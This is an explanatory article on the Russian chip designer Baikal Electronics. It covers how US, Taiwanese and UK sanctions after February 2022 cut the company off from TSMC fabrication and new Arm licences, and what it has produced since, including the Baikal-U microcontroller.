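# Baikal Electronics and the 2022 chip sanctions on Russia

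## What was Baikal Electronics, and what did it depend on abroad?

Baikal Electronics is a Moscow company that designs processors, the chips that run a computer's programs. T-Platforms, a Russian maker of supercomputers, set it up in 2012, and its main purpose soon became to give the Russian state an alternative to the American firms Intel and AMD. Workstations and servers with Baikal chips went to Russian Railways and the Interior Ministry, among others, according to Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help* (2025). Baikal and an older designer, MCST, were the only two Russian companies whose processors could be used in both personal computers and servers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

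Baikal is a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips and pays another firm, called a foundry, to manufacture them. Until 2022, TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry, made all of Baikal's chips. TSMC suspended sales to Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which left Baikal without a manufacturer.

### How a processor gets made

Engineers design a processor by writing code that describes what each part of the chip should do. Specialised design software turns the code into a map of transistors and wires, then checks that the result will work at the intended speed. Electronics360's *Russian Fabless Startup Applies Some Imagination* (2015) reported that Baikal listed Synopsys, an American supplier of such software, among its partners.

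Few companies write the whole description themselves. The hardest part is the core, the block that executes instructions, and most designers license it ready-made. The core also fixes the chip's instruction set, the set of commands it can execute, which determines what software will run on it. A program built for Intel's x86 instruction set, for example, does not run directly on an Arm chip. *Russian Government Bets on ARM to Replace Intel and AMD* (Sverdlik, 2014) says that Arm, the British firm whose designs are in most smartphones, had "lowered the extremely high barrier of entry" for newcomers by licensing its technology. Baikal, one of those newcomers, took its first core from another British firm, Imagination Technologies, which then owned the MIPS instruction set, and its later cores from Arm.

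A core licence can grant two separate rights, one to design a chip with the core and one to have that chip manufactured. According to dfnc.ru's *New Challenges for Russian CPUs*, Baikal held both rights for its first three processor families but only the design right for the three successors it was developing when the sanctions came.

Much of a Baikal chip was licensed. According to prog.world's *Inside the Russian processor Baikal M*, the company's desktop processor used Arm's designs for its eight cores, its graphics unit and the network connecting the cores to their shared cache. Baikal itself chose the blocks, connected them to memory controllers and ports, and prepared the design for manufacture. About 50 engineers spent three years on this work. Baikal Electronics' brochure, *Высокопроизводительные энергоэффективные процессоры*, lists quality certificates covering research, design,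 integration and prototyping.

The work then left Russia. The foundry builds up the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer (the desktop chip needed ten layers of metal), and the wafer is then sawn into individual pieces, called dies. A packaging firm mounts each die in a case with electrical contacts. Baikal listed ASE, also a Taiwanese company, as its packaging partner. It also listed the Belgian research institute IMEC as a partner. IMEC helps run a service that lets small customers share a wafer, and Electronics360 suggested that Baikal may have used this service for its first samples.

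Fabrication was the only one of these foreign inputs that Russia could not replace. Manufacturers label each generation of their technology, or process node, by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Baikal's first chips needed a 28 nm process. In 2014 a Russian plant was making processors at 90 nm, several generations older, and an industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that 28 nm technology did not exist in the country. In October 2025 the head of Baikal, Andrey Evdokimov, still said that no Baikal processor could be produced entirely in Russia, according to www1.ru's *Producing Baikal processors in Russia turned out to be impossible* (2025).

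### Owners and money

*Решения на микропроцессорах семейства Baikal в области импортозамещения ИКТ*, a company presentation by Ставцев, dates Baikal Electronics' founding to 11 January 2012 and the start of development to the following year. Some of the early money came from the state. Rusnano, a government company that invests in nanotechnology, put 1.2 billion roubles (about $35.6 million at the time) into T-Nano, a T-Platforms affiliate that backed the chip project. Sverdlik, who took the figure from Kommersant, noted that nobody had disclosed how much of it was for Baikal. By 2020 Baikal was T-Nano's largest project, according to *Василий Шпак, Минпромторг* (2020), a press release from Rusnano's infrastructure fund (Фонд инфраструктурных и образовательных программ).

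The project appealed to the state partly for commercial reasons. State bodies and state-run firms were buying about 700,000 personal computers a year for $500 million and 300,000 servers for $800 million, according to figures from the news agency ITAR-TASS cited in AIwire's *Russia Launches ARM Chip Effort To End X86 Dependence*. Security mattered at least as much. Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance the year before, and AIwire saw the project as a probable response to the fear that American components might contain "back doors" for the US National Security Agency.

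The Varton group first invested in Baikal in 2020 and had taken control from T-Platforms by the middle of 2021. Varton also bought a stake in CloudBEAR, a Russian developer of processor cores. According to CloudBEAR, the group is also a shareholder in Astra Linux, whose operating system runs on Baikal's desktop chip. Baikal's staff grew from 97 to 120 during 2021.

T-Platforms was by then in serious trouble. Its founder, Vsevolod Opanasenko, had faced a criminal case for five years when T-invariant published *Sanity Check* (2024). The article firmly takes Opanasenko's side and centres on a contract to supply cheap computers to the traffic police. In October 2026 a Moscow commercial court added the Interior Ministry's claim for 357 million roubles to the register of Opanasenko's creditors, according to ПРАЙМ's *Суд признал 357 миллионов рублей долга основателя "Т-Платформ" перед МВД* (2026).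 The ruling concerns a debt and is not a criminal verdict.

### The Entity List, March to December 2013

On 8 March 2013, nine years before the invasion, the US Commerce Department put Baikal's parent company, T-Platforms, on its Entity List. Exports to organisations on the list need a licence, which officials usually refuse. The notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2013), gave two reasons. Export records named T-Platforms as the final recipient of several shipments of goods with both civilian and military uses, sent without the required licences. The US government also had "reason to believe" that the company developed computer systems for military users and produced computers for nuclear research.

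The listing required a licence for every item subject to US export rules, with a presumption that officials would refuse it, and applied to T-Platforms' offices in Germany and Taiwan as well as Moscow. Many manufacturers read the listing as a complete ban and held back even products that the US rules did not cover, according to insideHPC (2014), and T-Platforms had to suspend purchases of components, materials and semiconductors. Vzgliad's *Putin Accuses US of Unfair Competition in High-Tech Sector* (2013) reported that Vladimir Putin told a meeting of his science council that the listing was unfair competition and called for more work with European partners.

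T-Platforms applied to come off the list and succeeded on 31 December 2013. The committee of US departments that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Person from the Entity List Based on a Removal Request* (2013) cited the company's cooperation and its assurances that it would comply in future.

According to a widely repeated account, the listing also blocked a planned licence for Arm cores and pushed Baikal to use MIPS for its first chip. The evidence is circumstantial, but the dates fit well. A company timeline by Богданов, in *«Железо»*, has work on the MIPS chip starting in 2013, the year of the listing, and work on the Arm chip starting in 2014. The Arm licence also dates from 2014, according to prog.world. By 2015 an Arm executive was publicly welcoming Baikal's use of Arm's technology,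 in Design & Reuse's *Baikal Electronics Reveals Product Roadmap* (2015). If suppliers were refusing to sell T-Platforms goods that fell outside the US rules, a British licensor might well have hesitated to license its technology to a T-Platforms subsidiary, even though the notice did not name Baikal.

There are other explanations for Baikal's choice of MIPS. Tom Hackenberg, an analyst at IHS Technology, told Electronics360 that the choice was probably political, part of a Russian effort to get away from Intel's x86. That may explain why Baikal avoided x86, but Arm would have served that purpose equally well. *Russian 'Baikal-T1' Chip Comes With Dual-Core MIPS CPU And OmniShield Support*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a better explanation. It says the first chip was for network equipment, where manufacturers tend to prefer MIPS and an eight-core Arm processor would have been overkill. This is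 compatible with the listing having delayed the Arm licence, which it probably did, but it's less clear that Baikal would otherwise have built its network chip around Arm.

Whatever its reason for choosing MIPS, Baikal did not respond to T-Platforms' listing by reducing its reliance on foreign suppliers. Once T-Platforms was off the list, Baikal signed with Arm and designed all its later chips to be made at TSMC.

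### Three processors

By February 2022 Baikal had designed three processor families. The Intel and AMD equivalents below for Baikal-M and Baikal-S are the company's own claims.

| | Baikal-T1 | Baikal-M | Baikal-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and cores | MIPS, 2 cores (P5600) | Arm, 8 cores (Cortex-A57) | Arm, 48 cores (Cortex-A75) |
| Clock speed | 1.2 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 2.0–2.5 GHz |
| Process node | 28 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
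| Power | under 5 W | 30–35 W | 120 W |
| Intended use | network and industrial equipment | desktop PCs, small servers | servers, data storage |
| Engineering samples | 2015 | 2019 | late 2021 |
| Comparable chip | network chips from Broadcom and Freescale | Intel Core i3-7300T (2017) | Intel Xeon Gold 6148, AMD EPYC 7351 (both 2017) |
| Status in February 2022 | mass production since 2016 | early mass production | samples only |

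Baikal-T1 competed with specialised network processors such as Freescale's QorIQ T1020, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia’s first commercial computer chip to hit market in early 2016* (2015), which gave a price of about $60 and a planned first run of 100,000. It has no natural counterpart at Intel or AMD. After opening one up, ZeptoBars reported in *A look inside Russian 28nm MIPS CPU* (2017) that it was the first chip to implement Imagination's P5600 core in silicon.

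Baikal-M, the company's processor for ordinary office work, came late. In 2014 Kommersant described a plan to have an eight-core chip ready by the beginning of 2015, but Baikal did not present it until October 2019. Богданов dates the start of industrial production to 2020 and the first production runs of computers built on the chip to the second half of 2021. Around the same time, the PC maker iRU began using it in a workstation, according to RUSSOFT's *Russian Arm SoC now shipping in Russian PCs running Russian Linux*. Baikal-M therefore reached mass production only months before the supply stopped. The company chose to compare it with a low-power Intel chip from the cheaper end of the desktop range, which was nearly five years old by the time the iRU machines appeared.

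Baikal-S was much more ambitious, with over 15 billion transistors to Baikal-M's two billion or so. Baikal Electronics compared it with a 20-core Intel processor and a 16-core AMD one in a sales presentation, *Baikal-S*. It needed 48 cores to match them because each core was weaker, but total performance matters more for a server that shares its work among many users. Engineering samples had reached Moscow and worked, and mass production was due to begin in the second quarter of 2022.

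Hackenberg said in 2015 that none of the Russian and Chinese alternatives had come within two years of x86 in performance. At the end of 2021, Baikal was further behind than that by its own comparisons. Few buyers with a free choice would have accepted a slower processor that could not run their existing Windows programs directly.

### A protected market

Government rules limited what many of Baikal's customers could buy. Russia had a policy of import substitution, using procurement rules and subsidies to replace foreign products with domestic ones, and three decrees applied it to computers. Decree 719, of July 2015, sets the tests a product must pass to count as made in Russia. Decree 878, of July 2019, created a register of Russian electronics and gave listed products an advantage in state purchasing. Decree 2013, of December 2020, required state-owned companies to buy a minimum share of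 Russian goods, and a companion decree did the same for government bodies.

Officials planned to go further. Vasily Shpak, who ran the electronics department at the Ministry of Industry and Trade, told a Baikal conference in November 2020 that a computer would soon count as Russian only if its central processor was Russian. He also described a proposal, then close to approval, to ban purchases of foreign equipment wherever the register listed a Russian equivalent. The head of an electronics industry association, who also spoke there, said that from mid-2021 telecoms equipment would need a Russian processor to enter its own official register.

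Svetlana Legostaeva, a former chief executive of Baikal who by then headed a consortium of computer makers, was the most sceptical speaker at the event. She said that Russian products had a 30 per cent preference in state tenders, but that this benefited only the supplier, not the buyer. Russian machines had 13 per cent of the domestic market, against a target of 44 per cent for 2024, and many customers distrusted or even feared them. Baikal seems to have seen the protected market as a place to start, since Bogdanov set the company the goal of selling outside regulated markets from 2024 or 2025.

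All this protection depended on the chips counting as Russian, even though TSMC made them in Taiwan. Decree 719 allowed for that by recognising two levels of Russian microchip. According to prog.world, a second-level chip can be fabricated abroad, but its developer must own the rights to the design documents and carry out design, development and testing in Russia. A first-level chip must meet the same conditions and also be made in a Russian factory, which was not possible for any modern processor. The ministry accepted Baikal-M at the second level in October 2020, and Baikal advertised Baikal-S on the same basis.

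The second level made sense as an answer to the worry about back doors. A customer who fears spying wants to know who controls the design, and Baikal controlled it, but only up to a point because the cores were Arm's. The rule did not address the risk that a foundry might refuse the order, even though suppliers had done much the same to T-Platforms in 2013. Baikal's forecasts did not account for that risk either. Bogdanov projected output of 300,000 processors in 2022 and 600,000 in 2025.

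## How did the 2022 controls stop its chips?

New US export rules took effect on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and TSMC stopped selling to Russian customers a day later. Taiwan and the United Kingdom added their own measures over the next three months. The US and Taiwanese rules cut Baikal off from its foundry, and the British sanctions prevented it from getting new licences from Arm.

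### The US rule, applied to one wafer

Export controls usually apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. The United States also has foreign direct product rules, which extend its controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) created such a rule for all of Russia.

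The rule can cover a wafer of Baikal-M processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Russian customer, even though the wafer never enters the United States. It applies if TSMC made the wafer directly with certain US software or technology, or if the factory or a major component of it is itself a product of such software or technology. One important machine can therefore be enough. No advanced foundry could realistically do without American tools, and the Bureau relied on this, citing the "global dominance" of US software, technology and equipment.

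The rule applies only if the companies involved know that the chips are going to Russia, but US law defines knowledge broadly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022), it includes awareness that this is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company wilfully avoids the facts. TSMC could hardly have claimed not to know that chips for a customer in Moscow were going to Russia, and its annual report for 2022 describes a policy of requiring customers to declare a product's end use and export classification before shipment.

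TSMC therefore needed a US licence to send the wafer anywhere on its way to Russia. The rule covers shipments to "any destination", so manufacturers cannot escape it by splitting the work between countries. For example, TSMC would have needed a licence to send the wafer to a packaging firm in Malaysia if it knew that the finished chips would go on to Moscow. The Bureau's policy was to refuse such licences, with exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian aid.

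The US rule exempted countries that had promised similar controls. The first were the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the UK. Taiwan was not among them, so the rule applied directly to TSMC's exports.

The rule also applied to every buyer in Russia, whereas in 2013 the Commerce Department had acted against T-Platforms by name. The US also sanctioned Baikal by name, but accounts differ on when. Computing's *UK bans Russian chip makers from licensing Arm architecture* gives March 2022, while Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering 'Russian' Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* gives mid-September. The two articles may be referring to different lists, since more than one US department keeps one. TSMC had stopped selling to Russia before either date.

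### TSMC's halt

On 25 February TSMC said it was "fully committed to complying with the new export control rules" (Reuters, *Taiwan's TSMC says to comply with export control rules on Russia*, 2022). The same day, it reportedly told Russian customers that it was suspending sales (TechCentral.ie, *AMD, Intel and TSMC reportedly block chip sales to Russia*, 2022). Taiwan's government had just promised to join the sanctions but did not announce specific export curbs until 1 March, so the US rule was probably the main reason for the suspension.

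TSMC had already given up a far bigger customer, the Chinese company Huawei, under American pressure. According to its annual report, TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, after the US tightened its controls on that company.

TSMC's last recorded shipment to Baikal was on 25 March 2022, a month after the halt, according to trade data cited by Exovera. The chips may have left Taiwan earlier and been recorded only on arrival. Baikal's last recorded delivery from abroad came through China that August and appears to have contained aluminium parts for Baikal-S, supplied by a Taiwanese maker of server mounts.

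### Taiwan's limits

Taiwan first restricted exports to Russia in March 2022, and its trade bureau issued a list of 57 controlled items on 6 April, as Tsai and Chen (2022) explain in *Taiwan Issues List of Russia-related Export Controls*. Exporters needed a permit for anything on the list. Those without a permit whose goods might be relevant to the list had to sign a statement for customs that the shipment contained none of the 57 items. On 1 June, the economics ministry published a list covering both Russia and Belarus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Taiwan bans exports of all high-tech chips to Russia, Belarus*. Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, dates Taiwan's limits on chip exports to that month, although controls on Russia were already in place.

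Wang reports in *Russian export controls tightened* that the list took effect immediately and that the bureau promised to scrutinize applications strictly. The penalty was a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$102,000) or a suspension of the exporter's trading licences for up to a year, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Sanctions in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. TSMC could easily have paid the fine, but it depends on exports and could not have risked the suspension.

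Urusov describes the limits as a ban on chips that run above 25 MHz, have more than 144 pins or process 32 bits or more at a time. The 2024 edition of Taiwan's *List of High-Tech Goods for Export to Russia and Belarus* is narrower. It does not control a processor for being 32-bit unless the processor also performs at least 5 gigaflops, or five billion calculations a second on numbers with a decimal point. The 144-pin limit applies only to custom chips whose function is unknown or whose export status is unclear to the manufacturer. hi-tech.ua's *Taiwan will ban the supply of chips with frequencies above 25 MHz* gives the same numbers for the 2022 version.

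A processor needs a permit if it exceeds any one of the limits, and Baikal-M exceeds at least two:

- **Clock speed.** Baikal-M runs at 1.5 GHz, or 1,500 MHz, which is 60 times the limit.
- **Performance.** It has eight 64-bit cores, each running through 1.5 billion cycles a second. Even at one calculation per cycle, that makes 8 × 1.5 = 12 gigaflops, more than twice the limit. The true peak is higher, because each core can do several calculations at once.
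- **Pins.** This limit does not apply, because TSMC knew what Baikal-M was.

Baikal could not have slowed the chip enough to meet the 25 MHz limit, since desktop processors had passed that speed by about 1990. Even Baikal-T1, the small network chip, runs at 48 times the limit. By 2024 the Taiwanese list also covered the whole customs category for processors, regardless of speed.

### The Arm licences

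On 4 May 2022 the UK added 63 names to its financial sanctions list, including Baikal and its Russian rival MCST. *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022), from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces such sanctions, required people to freeze any funds or economic resources they held for anyone on the list. It also barred them from making funds or assets available to those listed, directly or indirectly, without an OFSI licence. Breaking these rules is a criminal offence.

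The UK sanctioned Baikal under an urgent procedure that let it rely on an ally's sanctions, at first the EU's. Lursoft's *Baikal Electronics JSC*, a record of the listing, shows that the UK later cited Canada's sanctions instead and finally gave its own reason. The British government said Baikal was one of Russia's largest chip manufacturers and so supported the Russian state by working in a strategic sector.

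As a British company, Arm could no longer grant Baikal a new core licence, because a licence is a valuable asset. Urusov adds that British companies could not accept Baikal's payments either. Baikal's existing licences remained valid, according to Urusov and Computing.

Since those licences included manufacturing rights, Baikal could still have Baikal-M and Baikal-S made without infringing Arm's rights if it found a willing foundry. But according to dfnc.ru, it had only the right to design their planned successors, Baikal-M2, Baikal-L and Baikal-S2. Its engineers could finish those designs, but any foundry that made the chips would infringe Arm's patents. Urusov thought it extremely unlikely that any company would agree to make them.

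Even the older licences may have been hard to use. Arm's customers usually pay a royalty on each chip they ship. If Baikal's contracts worked that way, Arm would have needed permission from the Treasury to accept the royalties.

Baikal could have avoided Arm by redesigning its processors around an open instruction set such as RISC-V. dfnc.ru estimated that this would cost up to 1 billion roubles and take one to two years. That looks optimistic, because about 50 engineers had needed three years to develop Baikal-M, even with ready-made cores.

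### Why Baikal could not simply change foundry

The code that describes a processor can be reused at another foundry, but the physical layout has to be redone. Each foundry gives its customers design rules, such as how thin a wire can be and how close it can run to its neighbour, and models of how its transistors behave. Baikal's engineers had designed Baikal-M's layout for TSMC's 28 nm process, and another foundry's 28 nm process would have different rules and transistors.

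To move the chip, engineers would have to produce a new layout, check again that signals arrive on time, and order a new set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit. They would then have to test new samples before mass production. Urusov considers this only marginally easier than developing a chip from scratch. That may be a little too pessimistic, since Baikal could reuse the code, but it would still have to repeat some of the slowest and most expensive stages of the work.

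Baikal Electronics would also have needed a foundry willing to take the order. Baikal-S required a factory capable of 16 nm or better. On Exovera's list of places with such factories, only China is not a close US ally or partner. The obvious candidate was the Chinese foundry SMIC. According to Urusov, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened in effect in March 2022 to shut SMIC down if it supplied Russia.

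SMIC had good reason to believe the threat. The foreign direct product rule applied to Chinese factories that used American equipment as well as to TSMC, and US sanctions had already damaged Huawei, another large Chinese company. In October 2022 Washington also barred American companies and citizens from helping Chinese firms make chips at 16 nm or below, and it could still extend those restrictions to SMIC's older production lines. Baikal could offer SMIC little in return for the risk, since it had ordered only a few hundred thousand chips from TSMC.

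Urusov concluded in July 2023, based on Chinese firms' incentives, that they would probably observe the sanctions. He did not report that any particular foundry had turned Baikal down.

### How many chips Baikal received

Nearly all the figures come from Baikal itself, mostly from its chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov. He gave the main ones in remarks reported in *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (www1.ru). Others come from a company presentation and an interview covered in *Russia's Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012* (Tom's Hardware).

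| | Chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered from TSMC | over 200,000 | www1.ru |
| Received before spring 2022 | about 60,000 | www1.ru |
| Stuck in Taiwan, finished or part-finished | over 150,000 | www1.ru |
| Delivered to the Russian market by 2019 | 17,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Sold by the end of 2024 | 85,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Baikal-S ordered, then cancelled | 15,000 | Tom's Hardware |
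| Baikal-S imports planned for 2022 and 2023 | 10,000 and 30,000 | Exovera |

The figures for orders, deliveries and stranded chips are consistent, since 60,000 delivered and 150,000 stranded make 210,000 ordered. But Baikal cannot have sold 85,000 processors if it had received only 60,000, and Tom's Hardware says that TSMC made all 85,000 before 2022. The most likely explanation is that the 60,000 were deliveries under Baikal's most recent orders and did not include the 17,000 chips delivered by 2019. Adding those gives 77,000, which is still about 8,000 short of the sales figure, though rounding may explain some of the gap.

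Most of the 85,000 chips were the small Baikal-T1. Evdokimov told the Russian news site CNews that the 150,000 lost in Taiwan were all Baikal-M, the desktop chip. He has also described them as "produced or partially produced", so some may still be wafers or unpackaged dies. He says Baikal has received neither the chips nor a refund.

Some evidence from outside the company supports this. In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told a parliamentary committee that batches of Russian processors had been ordered and produced but not delivered. He said that Russian firms had made 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed chips that year and would have made many more with the missing batches. But Shadayev didn't say how many chips were missing, and Meduza's report covers MCST's processors as well as Baikal's. The trade data confirm roughly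 when the shipments stopped but not how many chips were left behind.

At least one shipment was also stopped outside Taiwan. Tom's Hardware, citing CNews, reports that officials confiscated some Baikal-T1 chips on their way into Belarus from Latvia.

The Baikal-S figures are compatible because 10,000 and 30,000 were the planned imports for two successive years, while 15,000 was the number actually ordered, enough for the first year and part of the second. The order was never filled, and Baikal-S never reached mass production at TSMC.

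## What has the company managed to make since 2022?

Baikal has put one new chip into volume production since 2022, a simple microcontroller called Baikal-U. It has also sold about 1,000 Baikal-S server processors, which TSMC probably made before the sanctions. In autumn 2026 it was demonstrating the core of an AI chip that did not yet exist in silicon.

### The 2023 bankruptcy

T-Platforms, Baikal's former parent, went bankrupt, but several technology sites mistakenly reported in mid-2023 that Baikal had. One of these reports was Tom's Hardware's *Russian Chipmaker Baikal Goes Bankrupt, Assets Valued at Only $5 Million*. The mistake is easy to trace in Zuhair's *It Might Be The End of Road For Russian CPU Manufacturer, Baikal*, which described Baikal as part of T-Platforms even though Varton had taken over two years earlier.

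The auction that prompted the story was for patents and other rights connected with Baikal's processors, valued at 484 million roubles (about $5 million). Evdokimov, Baikal's chief executive, told CNews that the transfer would not hinder the company. T-Platforms' last shares in Baikal were apparently for sale too. The only figure for the size of this stake, 1 per cent, comes from an anonymous reader who corrected Tom's Hardware on its forum. That is weak evidence, though such a small stake would fit with Varton's control. Tom's Hardware repeated the error in 2025, when it again mentioned Baikal's "bankruptcy in mid-2023".

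Baikal had 81 employees in 2019 and 120 to 130 around the end of 2021. The higher figure comes from a Baikal Electronics presentation, which lists 70 of them as engineers and developers. By spring 2025 the company had grown to 205 employees and had four offices, according to www1.ru's *More than 85 thousand new processors were brought to Russia* (2025). Evdokimov was still in charge in September 2026.

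The company reports headcounts and chip numbers in its announcements, but not revenue or profit, so there are only indirect signs of its financial health. It hired about 75 people in the three years after it lost its manufacturer, when it had few chips to sell. Its owners or the state probably paid for much of this hiring.

### Packaging chips in Russia

After TSMC's halt, Baikal turned to Russian firms for packaging. This could help only if it had dies to package.

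About half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective, according to a report in the business newspaper Vedomosti cited by Morphy in *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate*. The newspaper's source blamed badly configured equipment and a shortage of trained technicians. Baikal planned to bring in more packaging partners, including Mikron, Russia's most advanced chipmaker.

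At that defect rate, Baikal needed two dies for every working processor, and unlike most chip companies, it had no obvious way to order more. It is unclear where the dies came from. Morphy repeats a suggestion that a Chinese foundry made them, but they could just as well have been TSMC dies that Baikal received before the halt.

Russian packaging has since improved, at least for simple chips. The Russian microcontroller maker NIIET produced the first commercial batch on its own packaging line in February 2025. The line packaged about 1.5 million chips in a year and has a planned capacity of 10 million, according to *НИИЭТ начал серийные поставки микроконтроллеров RISC-V российским производителям электроники* (2026). But microcontrollers have far fewer contacts to connect than desktop or server processors, so this doesn't show that Russia can reliably package a Baikal-M.

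Baikal also seems to have tried to bring in finished chips. Officials confiscated Baikal-T1 processors on the way from Latvia to Belarus, and Tom's Hardware treats the shipment as part of a failed smuggling attempt. If so, some of Baikal's stock was in Europe, not only in Taiwan.

### A thousand server processors

About 1,000 Baikal-S processors reached Russia in autumn 2024. Vasily Shpak, by then deputy minister of industry and trade, announced their arrival, according to TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024). Buyers were already waiting for them. www1.ru reported that most went to a large, partly state-owned company, which used them to fill government orders. Baikal declined to tell CNews how it had solved its supply problem.

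Exovera, which sells intelligence reports, suspects that a Chinese foundry made the chips, most likely SMIC. It calls its evidence "not conclusive" and relies on three clues:

- **The delivery itself.** Nobody declared where the chips came from, and Baikal expected another batch at the end of 2025. Exovera thinks a second batch points to a new production run.
- **A certificate.** In January 2025 the Russian accreditation service issued Baikal-S with a declaration of conformity, a document that companies obtain before they import or make a product for sale. It named Russia as the place of origin, which cannot be true of a 16 nm chip.
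- **A job advertisement.** In May 2025 Baikal was looking for a project manager with experience of organising chip production abroad and an understanding of export control.

The certificate and the advertisement are weak evidence that SMIC made Baikal-S. Baikal would have wanted a certificate to sell the chip whoever had made it. In April 2025, a month before Exovera noted the advertisement, Baikal had started production of its new microcontroller, which probably also comes from a foreign factory. Baikal would need the advertised manager for that work even if it never made another Baikal-S.

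A simpler explanation is that TSMC made the 1,000 chips before the invasion and they had been stuck abroad ever since. According to TrendForce, Shpak said when he announced the delivery that recent shipments of Baikal processors included products that logistical problems had held up outside Russia. Old stock would also fit the report that TSMC made all of the 85,000 processors Baikal had sold, since that total includes Baikal-S. *Baikal Electronics hits 85,000-processor milestone as new microcontroller goes into production* (Ali, 2025) gives the same account as Tom's Hardware, but both articles draw on CNews, so they count as one source.

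Exovera thought the chips were less likely to be old stock, because so much time had passed and Taiwan's controls were strict. The Latvian seizure weakens that objection, since chips that had already left Taiwan would not have needed a Taiwanese permit. A better objection is that Baikal-S never entered mass production, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023, so the 1,000 chips would have to come from an early batch. But mass production had been only months away, and a foundry would be making such batches at that stage.

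Old stock is therefore somewhat more likely to be the source. But Baikal had two and a half years to adapt the design for another foundry, and it would have good reason to hide a Chinese supplier that feared American sanctions. The second batch would be better evidence of where the chips come from, especially if it contained many thousands of them.

News from 2026 does not show whether Baikal has had more chips made since 2022. In May, Baikal agreed with the computer maker Aquarius and the developer of Astra Linux to offer ready-made systems based on its processors, according to www1.ru's *A New Step in Import Substitution* (2026). In November, Baikal Electronics and two partners completed a storage system for Moscow State University's new supercomputer, using servers with Baikal-S processors. The university had asked for compatibility with Baikal chips, and the science ministry helped to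 pay. A project like this needs few processors, so the original 1,000 could easily have supplied it.

### Why Russian factories cannot help

Mikron's most advanced production line works at 90 nm, but Baikal-M was designed for 28 nm. The area of a transistor grows roughly with the square of the node, although node names no longer match any exact dimension. At 90 nm, Baikal-M's circuit would therefore be about (90 ÷ 28)² ≈ 10 times larger. Each wafer would yield far fewer chips, and each chip would be more likely to have a defect that ruins it. The larger transistors would also be slower and use more power. These problems would be worse for Baikal-S, which was designed for 16 nm.

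A better factory needs better lithography machines, which project the pattern of the circuit onto the wafer. In March 2025 the Russian developer ZNTC completed a machine for 350 nm chips and planned to demonstrate one for 130 nm in 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Russia aims for homegrown 28 nm chips by 2030*. Both machines are for older generations of chip than Mikron already makes. To make finer chips, Russian plants rely on imported machines, such as second-hand scanners from the Dutch firm ASML.

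Russian officials and manufacturers hope to reach 28 nm soon, which TSMC achieved in 2011. Konstantin Trushkin, deputy director of Baikal's rival MCST, expects the first 28 nm plants to open between 2028 and 2030 and thinks server processors made entirely in Russia could follow by 2031. Unless China supplies the equipment, this schedule looks very optimistic, because Russia had not yet demonstrated its own 130 nm machine when Trushkin made the forecast.

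In 2022 the government announced $38.3 billion for the microelectronics industry and $5 billion for newer process nodes and higher output, according to Morphy. An earlier project shows the risk of such spending. In 2008 the chipmaker Angstrem guaranteed an €815 million loan for a plant that was to make chips at 110 to 130 nm. The project failed, and claims over the debt grew to €1.3 billion, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Angstrem's net loss in 2024 was 236.3 billion roubles ($3.21 billion), 47 times its annual revenue.

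### Baikal-U

Baikal's new product, the Baikal-U microcontroller, avoids several of these problems because it is much simpler. A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip, with its own memory, that controls a device such as an electricity meter or a motor. Baikal-U is meant to replace the STM32F4 and STM32F7, two popular microcontroller families from the European firm STMicroelectronics.

Its cores come from CloudBEAR, a Russian developer part-owned by Varton. They use RISC-V, so Baikal does not need a licence from Arm. One fast core can run tasks with strict timing, such as driving a motor, while a second fast core runs the rest of the software. A slower third core handles inputs and outputs.

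Frontier India's *Russia’s Baikal-U Microcontroller Challenges STM32 with Higher Performance* reports Baikal's claim that its chip scores 1,788 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors, 65 per cent more than the 1,082 of a comparable STM32F7. Much of that difference may come from the Baikal chip's extra cores, since an STM32F7 has only one. The recommended price is about 950 roubles, falling to 550 for large orders.

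Production was slow to start. Ali says it began in April 2025, but that September the company was still announcing that it was "ready for mass production in almost any quantity", according to www1.ru (2025). In February 2026 Evdokimov set a target of 1 million chips for the year. www1.ru reported that the planned volumes of Russian competitors were a fifth of that.

The largest known order came in March 2026 from Reglab, which makes industrial automation equipment. It was for at least 1.5 million chips worth over 1 billion roubles (about $12 million), according to www1.ru's *Baikal to Supply 1.5 Million Baikal-U Chips Under 1 Billion Ruble Contract*. Baikal was to deliver the first 150,000 by the end of June.

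www1.ru says Baikal will ship all 1.5 million chips within a year, whereas Frontier India says the contract runs for five years. Five years is more plausible, even though Frontier India is a minor outlet, because Baikal planned to supply only about 1 million chips to the whole market in 2026. A five-year contract would average 300,000 chips a year, which fits well with a first delivery of 150,000.

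It is unclear whether Reglab received that first delivery on time. Frontier India reports Baikal's claim that production was close to 1 million chips in summer 2026, but this is a figure for chips made, not delivered. On 24 September Baikal Electronics announced four new versions, including a bare die for customers who want to do their own packaging, and said all were available in unlimited quantities. That suggests supply was no longer the main constraint, though it does not show that customers had bought the chips already made.

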